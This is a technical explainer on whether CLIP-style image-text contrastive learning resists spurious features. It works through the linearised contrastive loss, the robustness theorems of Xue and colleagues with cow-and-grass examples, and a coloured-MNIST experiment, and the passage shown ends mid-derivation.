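# Does image-text contrastive learning resist spurious features? The theory and its fit with experiment

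## The objective, the spurious features and the simplified loss used in the proofs

Image-text contrastive learning trains two neural networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector. Training pushes an image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP loses less accuracy than ordinary image classifiers when the test images come from a different source than the training images, and several groups have tried to prove that the contrastive objective, or the content of the captions, explains this. The proofs mostly concern spurious features, which are backgrounds or other incidental features that correlate with a class in the training images but not in later ones.

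### A cow on grass

The standard example of a spurious feature is the grass in a photograph of a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, ClarifAI. For cows on an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its five most confident tags included water, beach and seashore but no animal; for another, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". They also ran a controlled test with pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on some camera locations got 19% of the animal pictures wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new locations was still more than double, so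 scenery is probably not the only cause, since lighting and camera angle also vary from place to place.

The definitions here and some arithmetic later use a made-up collection of 200 photographs, with 100 cows (95 on grass and 5 on sand) and 100 camels (95 on sand and 5 on grass). The animal's appearance is the core feature, because it indicates the class in any photograph. The ground is a spurious feature, because it is correlated with the class in this collection but may not be elsewhere. The minority examples are the ten photographs in which an animal stands on the other animal's usual ground. Distribution shift means that the test data follow a different distribution from the training data, for example when the test photographs pair animals and ground at random.

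A classifier that uses only the ground would correctly classify 95% of new photographs collected in the original way, 50% of the shifted ones and none of the minority examples. An ordinary held-out test set would hardly reveal the problem.

### How CLIP trains and classifies

CLIP's training data are 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the web. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $t_j$ for the $j$-th caption, and $f$ and $g$ for the two encoders, whose outputs have length one. The similarity of an image and a caption is the inner product $s_{ij} = f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)$. For each image, a softmax turns the $N$ similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the image's own caption:

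$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The full loss averages this over the batch, does the same with images and captions swapped, and takes the mean of the two. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) points out that this is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks the true partner from a list. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, the list has 32,768 texts.

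A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates training on the captions that the model still confuses with the right one. Suppose an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with a single rival. At $\tau = 1$, the softmax gives the right caption a probability of about 0.52, so the loss can still fall substantially. At $\tau = 0.01$, the odds in its favor are $e^{10}$ to one, and the pair contributes almost nothing further to training.

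The contrastive loss does not use class labels. A large batch may well contain several captions about cows, and the loss rises if the model matches a photograph of a brown cow to the caption of a white one. The loss of a classifier trained on labels has no comparable term, since all cows share a label.

To classify an image without further training, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", encodes the prompts, and picks the class whose prompt has the highest similarity with the image:

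$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \; f(x)\cdot g(p_y)$$

This is called zero-shot classification. For a fixed set of prompts, it amounts to a linear classifier on the image vectors, with weights from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. OpenAI reported that CLIP, used this way, matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50.

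### Effective robustness, and what CLIP's results left open

Raw accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that does better on ordinary test images nearly always does better on shifted ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that trend to be remarkably tight. Across 78 standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the same test set. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to the trend and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its height above the curve:

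$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 68% under shift, and those with 90% get 80%. Then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4, although B is more accurate on both tests. The example suggests that a high $\rho$ does not guarantee a useful model. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand adversarial pixel changes were on average 6.7 points above the trend on a test made of video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions of those models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without this training.

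Before CLIP, gains on this measure were small. Among the more accurate models in that study, the leading outliers on shifts between datasets were one or two points above the trend, and all of them had trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. CLIP's gains were much larger. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP shrinks the robustness gap by up to 75%.

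OpenAI also reported in the announcement that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but did not improve its average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. OpenAI conjectured that models trained on a benchmark "cheat" by fitting its peculiarities, which a zero-shot model cannot do.

The cause of CLIP's robustness is unclear because CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways. Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, language during training, prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. Their experiments suggested that the kind of images was responsible. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the images cannot be the only cause, and prove theorems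 in which the contrastive loss and detailed captions also improve robustness.

The theorems concern spurious features such as the grass behind a cow, so they apply to CLIP's results only to the extent that such features cause the accuracy drops on shifted datasets. ImageNetV2 has no designated spurious feature. It was collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and accuracy still fell. Spurious features are a reasonable guess for some shifts, such as ObjectNet, which shows objects against random backgrounds, but they are less obviously the cause of others.

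### A loss with a minimiser one can write down

The minimiser of CLIP's loss has no simple formula in terms of the training data, so it is hard to prove anything about the features that training favours. The theorems therefore use a simpler loss from *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies robustness to wrongly matched image-text pairs in the training data, not to distribution shift.

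To see where the simple loss comes from, divide the top and bottom of CLIP's softmax by $e^{s_{ii}/\tau}$. The loss for image $i$ becomes

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

Only the differences between wrong and right similarities matter. Nakada and colleagues treat this as one member of a family of losses in which other increasing functions may stand in place of the logarithm and the exponential. The plainest choice is to use no function at all and keep the sum of the differences $s_{ij}-s_{ii}$. They also make the encoders linear. An image is a vector $x$ of input values, its representation is $W_I x$ for some matrix $W_I$, and likewise a caption $t$ becomes $W_T t$. Over $n$ training pairs the linearised contrastive loss is

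$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|W_I^\top W_T\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and $\rho$ is now a positive constant (nothing to do with effective robustness). The quadratic penalty has to be there. Without it, one could multiply both encoders by ever larger numbers and drive the loss down without limit.

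The derivation of the minimiser takes a few lines. With linear encoders the similarity is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_I^\top W_T\, t_j$, so the two matrices enter the loss only through their product $M = W_I^\top W_T$, and $s_{ij} = x_i^\top M t_j$. Write $\langle A, B\rangle$ for the inner product of two matrices, that is, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Then $s_{ij} = \langle M, x_i t_j^\top\rangle$. Each $s_{ii}$ occurs $n-1$ times in each half of the double sum, and the two halves contain the same mismatched pairs, so collecting terms gives

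$$\mathcal{L}(M) = -\langle M, S\rangle + \frac{\rho}{2}\|M\|_F^2, \qquad S = \frac1n\sum_i x_i t_i^\top - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} x_i t_j^\top$$

The matrix $S$ is the average product over matched pairs minus the average product over mismatched pairs. Multiplying out shows that it equals $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(t_i-\bar t)^\top$, the ordinary cross-covariance matrix of images and captions. Now complete the square:

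$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \frac{\rho}{2}\Big\|M - \frac{S}{\rho}\Big\|_F^2 - \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{2\rho}$$

The last term does not depend on $M$, so the loss is smallest at $M = S/\rho$.

However, if the representations have $p$ dimensions, $M$ can have rank at most $p$, so the minimiser is the closest such matrix to $S/\rho$. By the Eckart-Young theorem, this is the sum of the $p$ largest terms in the singular value decomposition of $S/\rho$. Xue and colleagues let $p$ be at least the number of underlying features, so the truncation need not discard any of them.

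### A prompt picks out a column

The entries of $S$ refer to input values, such as pixels, and features are easier to reason about. In the model of Xue and colleagues an image and its caption both arise from one list of underlying features ("cow", "grass" and so on). Each feature has a direction of its own in the image input and another in the text input, at right angles to the directions of the other features, and random noise comes on top. One can then swap $S$ for the much smaller cross-covariance matrix $C$ of the features themselves. Take an image with feature values $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and a text with feature values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ Their similarity after training is, up to noise and the constant factor $1/\rho$,

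$$\text{similarity} \approx \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i v_j$$

$C_{ij}$ is the covariance, over the training pairs, between feature $i$ in the images and feature $j$ in the captions. If pictures with grass tend to have captions that mention cows, the entry for grass and "cow" is large, and grass in a new picture raises that picture's similarity to any text about cows.

A prompt that names one feature $k$ has $v_k = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the double sum reduces to $\sum_i C_{ik}u_i$. This is a linear classifier on the image's features, with column $k$ of the matrix as its weights.

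In the 200 photographs, let the animal feature be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the ground feature +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let every caption mention both. The features agree in 190 photographs and disagree in 10, so their average product is 0.9, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The prompt for "cow" is $(1, 0)$ and selects the column $(1, 0.9)$. A cow on grass gets a similarity of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. A cow on sand gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, which is still higher than the camel prompt's −0.1, but any appreciable noise would reverse the order. If the ground feature is twice as strong, ±2 instead of ±1, the column becomes $(1, 1.8)$. The cow on sand then scores $1 - 3.6 = -2.6$, and the classifier labels it a camel.

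The linearised contrastive loss is therefore not robust by itself. In this example it does worse than a least-squares fit of the label to the two image features, which would put all its weight on the animal and none on the ground because the animal feature equals the label exactly. The contrastive minimiser weights each image feature by its own covariance with the caption feature and does not correct for correlation between the image features. Whether the model classifies a cow on sand correctly depends on the size of the animal's entry in the "cow" column relative to the ground's entry, and theorems that give contrastive learning an advantage require training data that make this ratio favourable.

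Caption words about grass fill the grass column, but a prompt that mentions only the cow does not use that column. In this model, describing the background more fully therefore does not weaken the association between grass and cows.

In these proofs, the zero-shot classifier's success also depends partly on a prompt free of the spurious feature. Xue and colleagues define the prompt for a class as the average feature vector of that class in the shifted test distribution, where grass and sand balance out and the background coordinate is zero. They compare this with the common practice of averaging many templates, such as "a good photo of a" and "a bad photo of a" followed by the class name. If the text encoder instead represented "a photo of a cow" by the training average, $(1, 0.9)$, the weights would be $(1.81, 1.80)$, and the margin for a cow on sand would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01.

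### What the simplification leaves out

The linearised loss drops the softmax, the temperature and nonlinear encoders, including the scaling of representations to unit length. Nakada and colleagues show that a link to the cross-covariance remains when the softmax is restored. If the encoders stay linear, each step of gradient descent on CLIP's loss, apart from the penalty, updates them as if to fit a reweighted cross-covariance matrix, in which mismatched pairs count for more if the model still confuses them with matched ones. The pairs' weights change as the encoders change, so the result describes the direction of each step but gives no formula for where training ends.

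The end point of training on the real loss can be quite different. According to *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026), the quantity that matters for that loss is the logarithm of the ratio between how often an image and a text occur together and how often they would if they were independent. In the example of the 200 photographs, suppose the captions name only the animal. A photograph of a cow on sand always comes with the caption "cow", which makes up half of all captions, so the ratio is 2. With the caption "camel" the ratio is 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The ground has no effect on either ratio. Encoders flexible enough to fit the ratio, given enough data, would easily match the minority examples to the right captions, whereas the linearised loss leaves a margin of 0.1. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but the calculation shows that the linearised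 loss can overstate the effect of a spurious feature as well as understate it.

Omitting the temperature is harder to justify. When the differences $s_{ij}-s_{ii}$ are small compared with $\tau$, CLIP's loss is approximately a constant plus a multiple of their sum, which is exactly the linearised loss without its penalty, so the approximation is good at high temperature. But *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) reports an experiment with the softmax loss in which the learned temperature went to zero, using 12,000 synthetic training pairs in a linear setting. If the temperature behaves similarly in training at scale, the linearised loss is most accurate at temperatures other than those CLIP ends up with. Xue and colleagues defend the linearised loss by arguing that it closely captures the dynamics of the popular contrastive losses,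 and they repeat their main comparisons with the real CLIP loss.

In the model, the cow and the grass are each a single direction in the input, and a linear encoder can extract one as easily as the other. In a photograph, grass is largely colour and texture, while a cow is a shape that appears in many poses and sizes, so a network may learn to detect grass much sooner. The linear model can represent that difference only as a difference in the strength or variance of the two features.

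## When the core feature varies more than the background

Grass looks much the same across photographs, while cows differ in colour, build and pose. Xue and colleagues build their first data model on this difference in variance. In the model, a classifier trained on labels relies mostly on the grass, while the zero-shot classifier relies mostly on the cow, provided the captions describe how each cow differs from others. Part of the predicted advantage, however, comes from the simplified loss rather than the captions.

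### Two Gaussian features

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel with equal probability, and a ground type $a$, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Two numbers describe the scene:

$$z_{\text{animal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_c^2), \qquad z_{\text{ground}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_s^2)$$

In the training data, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $q$ close to 1. In the shifted test data, $a$ is a coin flip, so half of the test examples are minority examples. The standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the animal feature is at least 1, while $\sigma_s$ shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The image and the caption each contain both numbers within a noisy vector whose dimension is at least roughly the number of training examples.

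At $\sigma_c = 1$ the classes overlap. About 16% of cows have a negative animal value, which means that they look more like camels in the only respect the model knows. Since the ground is uninformative in the shifted test, the best possible classifier there goes by the sign of the animal value. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Xue and colleagues round this ceiling up to 85%.)

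If the ground feature hardly varies around ±1, the accuracy of a linear classifier depends on a single ratio, $r$, the weight on the ground divided by the (positive) weight on the animal. A cow on sand gets the score $z_{\text{animal}} - r$ and a cow on grass gets $z_{\text{animal}} + r$. The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{1-r}{\sigma_c}\Big) \text{ on minority examples,} \qquad \Phi\Big(\frac{1+r}{\sigma_c}\Big) \text{ on all others.}$$

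Accuracy in the shifted test is the average of the two. Unshifted data contain almost no minority examples, so accuracy there is approximately $\Phi((1+r)/\sigma_c)$. Raising $r$ therefore improves accuracy on unshifted data but reduces it on minority examples such as cows on sand. The training methods differ in the $r$ they produce.

### Why the classifier trained on labels follows the grass

For supervised learning, Xue and colleagues use a theorem from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). It concerns logistic regression without regularisation on inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples, so that the classifier can fit every training label. Suppose that there are at least 100 minority examples, that they make up at most one in 2,001 of the training set, that $\sigma_c \ge 1$, and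 that $\sigma_s$ and the input noise are small enough. Then, with high probability, the classifier's accuracy on new minority examples is at most 1/3, which is worse than guessing. Even if it classifies all the other test examples correctly, its accuracy in the shifted test is at most $\frac12 + \frac12\cdot\frac13 = \frac23$.

These conditions are quite demanding. They imply at least 200,100 training examples, and at that size $\sigma_s$ can be no more than about 0.06.

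The proof counts how many examples the classifier has to memorise. In so many dimensions, the noise in one training input is nearly at right angles to the noise in every other, so the classifier can get one example right by putting weight on its noise pattern, without changing its output on the others. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared length of the weight vector. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the shortest vector that separates the training classes by a fixed margin, so training favours the features that leave the fewest examples to memorise.

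With 200,100 training examples, a classifier that used only the ground would have to memorise the 100 minority examples. A classifier that used only the animal would have to memorise at least the 16% of examples with a misleading animal value, about 31,700. The full proof also covers mixtures of the two features. Giving the minority examples more weight in the loss makes no difference here, because every such weighting leads to the same separating vector.

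But memorisation is only part of the explanation. Suppose $\sigma_c = 1$, the ground feature is exact, and one training example in 2,001 is a minority example. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution uses the sign of $2z_{\text{animal}} + 7.6\,a$, where 7.6 is the natural logarithm of 2,000. It is right on 99.95% of unshifted data and on 0.3% of minority examples. A supervised learner that found this optimal classifier would therefore do even worse on cows on sand than the theorem guarantees.

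Overparameterisation takes away a remedy, which is to reweight the loss so that each combination of label and background counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues prove that with this loss and without the noise dimensions, the error on the worst-classified combination stays below 1/4. They saw the same pattern on CelebA, a dataset of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. With the reweighted loss, error on the worst group was 25.6% for their smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%, although only 3.4% of the training data remained. So the 1/3 bound applies to supervised learning as usually practised, and someone who knows which examples belong to which group can do much better.

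### The zero-shot weights

On the contrastive side, the linearised loss leads to the cross-covariance matrix of image features and caption features. If the captions report both numbers in full, this is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma_c^2 & 2q-1 \\ 2q-1 & 1+\sigma_s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is the average of $z_{\text{animal}}^2$, which is 1 from the class plus $\sigma_c^2$ from the variation within it. The off-diagonal entries are the average of $ya$, which is $2q-1$, because the variation in the animal is independent of the variation in the ground. The prompt for "cow" is $(1, 0)$, which selects the first column, so the weights are $1+\sigma_c^2$ on the animal and $2q-1$ on the ground.

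With $\sigma_c = 1$ and $q$ close to 1, the weights are $(2, 1)$ and $r$ is 1/2. That gives 69.1% accuracy on minority examples, 93.3% on the others and 81.2% in the shifted test, about three points below the ceiling. Xue and colleagues prove that the effects of input noise and the finite training set on these figures shrink to zero as the training set grows.

The contrastive model's zero-shot classifier is more accurate than the supervised one under shift but less accurate on unshifted data. Xue and colleagues calculate an unshifted accuracy of 99.4% for the supervised model, using a step in the supervised proof that shows $r$ exceeds 1.51. The contrastive model's unshifted accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93.3% (given as 93.93% in their appendix). On a plot of shifted against unshifted accuracy, the contrastive classifier therefore lies above any rising trend line through the supervised one,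 which Taori and colleagues call positive effective robustness.

With full captions, the formula for minority accuracy simplifies to $\Phi(\sigma_c/(1+\sigma_c^2))$, which is highest at $\sigma_c = 1$, so more variance in the core feature does not always help. At $\sigma_c = 2$ the formula gives 65.5%, close to the ceiling of 69.1% that the greater overlap between the classes now imposes. At $\sigma_c = 0.5$ it also gives 65.5%, but there the animal's appearance alone would permit 97.7%. The contrastive theorem covers this second case, because its proof needs only that $\sigma_c$ be clearly larger than $\sigma_s$, but the supervised bound does not. The linearised loss weights a feature by its total variance, regardless of how cleanly the feature separates the classes. The resulting classifier is therefore close to the best possible when the core feature is noisy, but far worse than the best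 possible when the core feature is clean.

### How much the captions contribute

Real captions omit details, so Xue and colleagues assume that every caption includes the class and the type of ground, but includes the particular animal's deviation from its class average only with probability $\pi$. A caption that includes the deviation might describe what this cow looks like rather than just calling it a "cow". A separate probability governs whether the caption describes the particular patch of ground.

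The image always contains the animal's deviation and the caption contains it a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so the average product of the two is $\pi\sigma_c^2$. The animal's entry in the matrix drops from $1+\sigma_c^2$ to $1+\pi\sigma_c^2$, and the accuracy on minority examples becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2 + \pi\sigma_c^2 - 2q}{\sqrt{(1+\pi\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2q-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

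The theorem in the paper's main text has $\pi^2$ where this formula has $\pi$. The appendix has $\pi$, which agrees with the calculation just given. The difference matters only for intermediate values of $\pi$. With the square, captions that report the deviation half the time would give 58% instead of 63%.

The table shows the results for $\sigma_c = 1$, $q$ close to 1 and $\sigma_s$ close to 0. The figures for full captions and the supervised bounds come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its formulas.

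| Classifier | Weights (animal, ground) | Minority examples | Unshifted data | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Contrastive, captions always report the animal's variation | (2, 1) | 69.1% | 93.3% | 81.2% |
| Contrastive, captions report it half the time | (1.5, 1) | 63.1% | 95.2% | 79.1% |
| Contrastive, captions never report it | (1, 1) | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
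| Supervised | ratio above 1.51 | at most 33.3% | at least 99.4% | at most 66.7% |

The table omits how fully the captions describe the ground because this changes only the bottom right entry of the matrix, which the "cow" prompt does not use. The prompt's weight on the ground stays at $2q-1$, since the look of a particular patch of grass is independent of the animal on it.

### The part of the gain that comes from the loss

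Even when captions never describe how the animal varies, the contrastive model classifies 50% of minority examples correctly, compared with at most 33.3% for the supervised model. With full captions, the contrastive model's lead grows to at least 36 points. Captions containing only "cow, grass" account for at least 17 of those points, and describing the individual animal adds the other 19.

Those 17 points do not require the word "grass". If each caption were just the class label, the covariances of the two image features with the caption would be 1 and $2q-1$, and the weights would again be $(1, 1)$. These weights are also half the difference between the average cow image and the average camel image. Assigning each new image to the nearer average would give the same 50%, using labelled images and no text. In this data model, captions that are only labels do improve robustness relative to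 the supervised bound of Xue and colleagues, although they write in their introduction that such captions bring no gain. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, 2024) provides a loose empirical parallel: CLIP trained on captions made from class names was still more robust than supervised learning, though to class imbalance rather than distribution shift.

The 17 points arise because the linearised loss does not correct for correlation between features. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same solution as the penalty grows. Whether this helps depends on the data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ridge regression in a model where the label depends only on the core feature, apart from random noise, so the spurious feature adds no information about the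 label once the core feature is known. With plenty of data and no penalty, linear regression in this model barely relies on the spurious feature. The penalty introduces the reliance, and the penalty that minimises ordinary test error lies in a range where increasing it increases the reliance.

In the 200 photographs of cows and camels, too, the animal indicates the label exactly, and failing to correct for correlation hurts. In the Gaussian model, the ground indicates the label almost exactly, while the animal is a noisy indicator. Least squares then puts almost all its weight on the ground, and failing to correct for correlation helps. So the loss by itself can help or hurt, depending on which feature indicates the label more precisely in training.

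The figures also depend on the exact quadratic term in the simplified loss. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the linearised loss a standard analytic surrogate for CLIP's loss and uses it to study fine-tuning with a fixed text encoder. But in its version, the image encoder solves a least-squares problem whose targets come from the captions. The solution multiplies the cross-covariance by the inverse of the covariance among the image features, so it does correct for correlation. Applied to the Gaussian model, with a text encoder that preserves inner products, it gives the "cow" prompt weights of $(\pi, 1-\pi)$. Minority accuracy is then 84% with full captions, 50% when captions report the variation half the time, and essentially 0% when they never do.

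*When to Align, When to Predict* (Van Assel, Regev and colleagues, 2026) uses another linear idealisation, which rescales the representations of both modalities so that every direction has the same variance. In this model, how strongly alignment picks up a nuisance feature depends only on how well that feature correlates across image and text, because the feature's variance cancels out. Applied to the Gaussian model with full captions and no input noise, the solution gives the weights $(1, -1)$. The negative weight makes grass evidence against a cow, and the classifier gets 98% of minority examples right but only 50% of the others.

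In both of the first two versions, captions help when they describe how the animal varies. Almost all the quantitative results differ, including whether captions without that information do better than supervised learning or worse than the supervised bound. It seems reasonable to trust that captions with that information help, but to treat the 69% figure as specific to one penalty.

### Intra-class contrasting

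Xue and colleagues call the mechanism behind this theorem intra-class contrasting, because the loss also contrasts an image with the captions of other images in its class. To match a photograph of a cow to its own caption rather than another cow's, the encoders have to represent what distinguishes that cow. The grass helps little because it looks about the same behind all of them.

Leaving same-class comparisons out of the linearised loss shows how much of the effect comes from them. Let $m = (1, 2q-1)$ be the average feature vector of a cow, so that a camel's average is $-m$. The minimiser subtracts the average product of the mismatched pairs. That average is $mm^\top$ for pairs from the same class and $-mm^\top$ for pairs from different classes, so with two equally common classes they cancel and leave $C$. Without the mismatched pairs from the same class, the minimiser is proportional to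 $C + mm^\top$. Its "cow" column is $(3, 2)$ when the captions are full, and minority accuracy falls from 69% to 63%.

In the linearised loss, same-class comparisons account for about 6 of the 19 points that rich captions add. The other 13 come from the matched pairs, because an image and its caption share the same deviation. When captions never describe the deviation, accuracy is 50% with or without the comparisons. Same-class comparisons might matter more under CLIP's actual loss, which gives extra weight to captions that the model still confuses with the right one, since those would often be from the same class.

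A more serious limitation is that the animal feature in this model varies along the same line as the difference between cows and camels. A cow with a high animal value is more cow-like, and one with a value below zero looks like a camel. Much of the variation among real cows doesn't follow that line. A brown cow, for example, is no closer to being a camel than a white one. Suppose the animal feature is exactly ±1 and colour is a third feature, independent of species. Mentioning colour in the captions then fills in colour's own entry in the matrix but leaves the "cow" column at $(1, 2q-1, 0)$. The ratio $r$ is about 1, and mentioning colour doesn't help.

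Having to tell brown cows from white ones may still help a nonlinear network, because it has to find the cow before it can represent the cow's colour. This is plausibly the intuition behind the theorem, but the theorem does not prove it.

### A prompt that contains some grass

The results so far use a prompt with no ground component. If the prompt were the training average, which is close to $(1, 1)$ here, the weights would be the sum of both columns of $C$, or $(3, 2)$ for $\sigma_c = 1$ and full captions. Minority accuracy would fall from 69% to 63%, and accuracy in the shifted test from 81% to 79%. These drops are as large as those from halving the share of captions that describe the animal.

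It also makes the description of the ground matter slightly, because the bottom right entry of the matrix now contributes to the weights. Richer descriptions of the grass would increase the weight on the ground and make the classifier a little less robust.

### Coloured digits

Xue and colleagues tested the caption theorem on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue and the other 0.5% had one of three shades of red, with the colours swapped for the high digits. In the shifted test, every image got one of the six shades at random. The 0.5% minority share in training is ten times as large as the supervised theorem allows, so the experiment tests the direction of the effects but not the bound.

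The captions were vectors with 200 entries rather than text. The first entry encoded the digit, the second encoded the background colour, and all entries carried a little noise. With probability $\pi$ the first entry identified the exact digit, and otherwise it held the average value for its group, as if the caption read only "a low digit". The second entry worked the same way for the shade of the background, with its own probability. The image encoder was LeNet, a small convolutional network, and the text encoder was linear. Training used CLIP's loss, but without rescaling the representations to unit length. The supervised comparison was a LeNet trained on the two group labels.

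When most captions identified the exact digit, the contrastive model was more accurate than the supervised model in the shifted test. Its accuracy fell considerably as captions became less specific about the digit, but their specificity about the shade made little difference. The supervised model had the highest accuracy on unshifted data. These results agree with the theorem, and they are important evidence because the experiment used a softmax loss and a nonlinear image encoder, which remove two of the theorem's main simplifications. At least in this setting, the effect of captions does not depend on the quadratic penalty.

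Unlike in the Gaussian model, the classes here do not overlap, since a 3 always belongs to the low group. But the variation that the captions describe is unusually helpful, because the exact digit determines the class, and a network that can tell a 3 from a 2 has learned most of what it needs to tell a 3 from an 8. In photographs of cows, the closest equivalent would be a caption that names the breed. A caption that describes the cow's colour or posture is further from what the experiment tested.

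## When captions of one class describe features of another

Captions sometimes mention things that have nothing to do with the class of the photograph, such as a bare tree behind a wolf. The second data model of Xue and colleagues describes how such mentions could help a model classify trees. In their example, every training photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, so the labels don't determine whether "tree" refers to the plant or the colour. Photographs of wolves and ski resorts contain trees without leaves, and a caption that mentions one of these trees shows that the word refers to the plant. They call this inter-class feature sharing. In the data model it can raise accuracy under distribution shift from 50% to 100%, but when the spurious features are strong, the captions have to mention far more than real captions do.

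### The data model

There are $2m$ classes, arranged in $m$ pairs. Each pair has one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two classes of a pair have opposite signs. For trees, the core feature is +1 and greenness is $+\alpha$ in training, while the partner class has −1 and $-\alpha$. (Real trees have no such partner, but the pairing keeps the algebra short.) A photograph of a tree then has these values:

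| Feature | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Greenness | $+\alpha$ | $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ |
| Core feature of each other pair | $+\beta$ or $-\beta$ | $+\beta$ or $-\beta$ |
| Spurious feature of each other pair | $+\alpha\beta$ or $-\alpha\beta$ | $+\alpha\beta$ or $-\alpha\beta$ |

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature, and $\beta < 1$ is the strength of features that belong to other classes. Where a sign can be positive or negative, both are equally likely, independently of everything else, so a faint tree behind a wolf is as likely to be bare as green. Minority examples, such as bare trees in photographs of the class "tree", make up half of the shifted test and are absent from the training set.

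The model has no noise, and every possible training image occurs equally often. With 1,793 pairs, a number that comes up below, the training set would need more than $10^{1082}$ images. Xue and colleagues make the assumption for simplicity and write that the same conclusions hold with high probability for a large enough sample. This is plausible at least for contrastive learning, which depends only on averages over the training pairs.

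### Why β appears only on the diagonal

Assume first that captions report every feature. The linearised loss again leads to the cross-covariance matrix of image features and caption features. Features from different pairs have random relative signs, so their products average to zero. That leaves a separate two-by-two block for each pair:

$$\frac1m\begin{pmatrix} 1+(m-1)\beta^2 & \alpha \\ \alpha & \alpha^2\big(1+(m-1)\beta^2\big)\end{pmatrix}$$

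One image in $m$ belongs to the tree pair, and for that image the tree value in the image times the tree value in the caption is 1. For the other images the product is $\beta^2$, whichever sign the faint tree has, because squaring removes the sign. This gives the top left entry.

The off-diagonal entry depends on the product of greenness in the image and "tree" in the caption. In the tree pair, this product is always $\alpha$. In a wolf photograph, it is $+\alpha\beta^2$ or $-\alpha\beta^2$ with equal probability, so the two cancel on average. Trees in the background therefore strengthen the link between trees and the word "tree" without strengthening the link between greenness and that word.

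Write $A = 1+(m-1)\beta^2$. The prompt for "tree" selects the first column, so apart from the factor $1/m$ the classifier has weight $A$ on the tree and $\alpha$ on greenness. A bare tree in the shifted test then gets these scores:

- $A-\alpha^2$ for its own class
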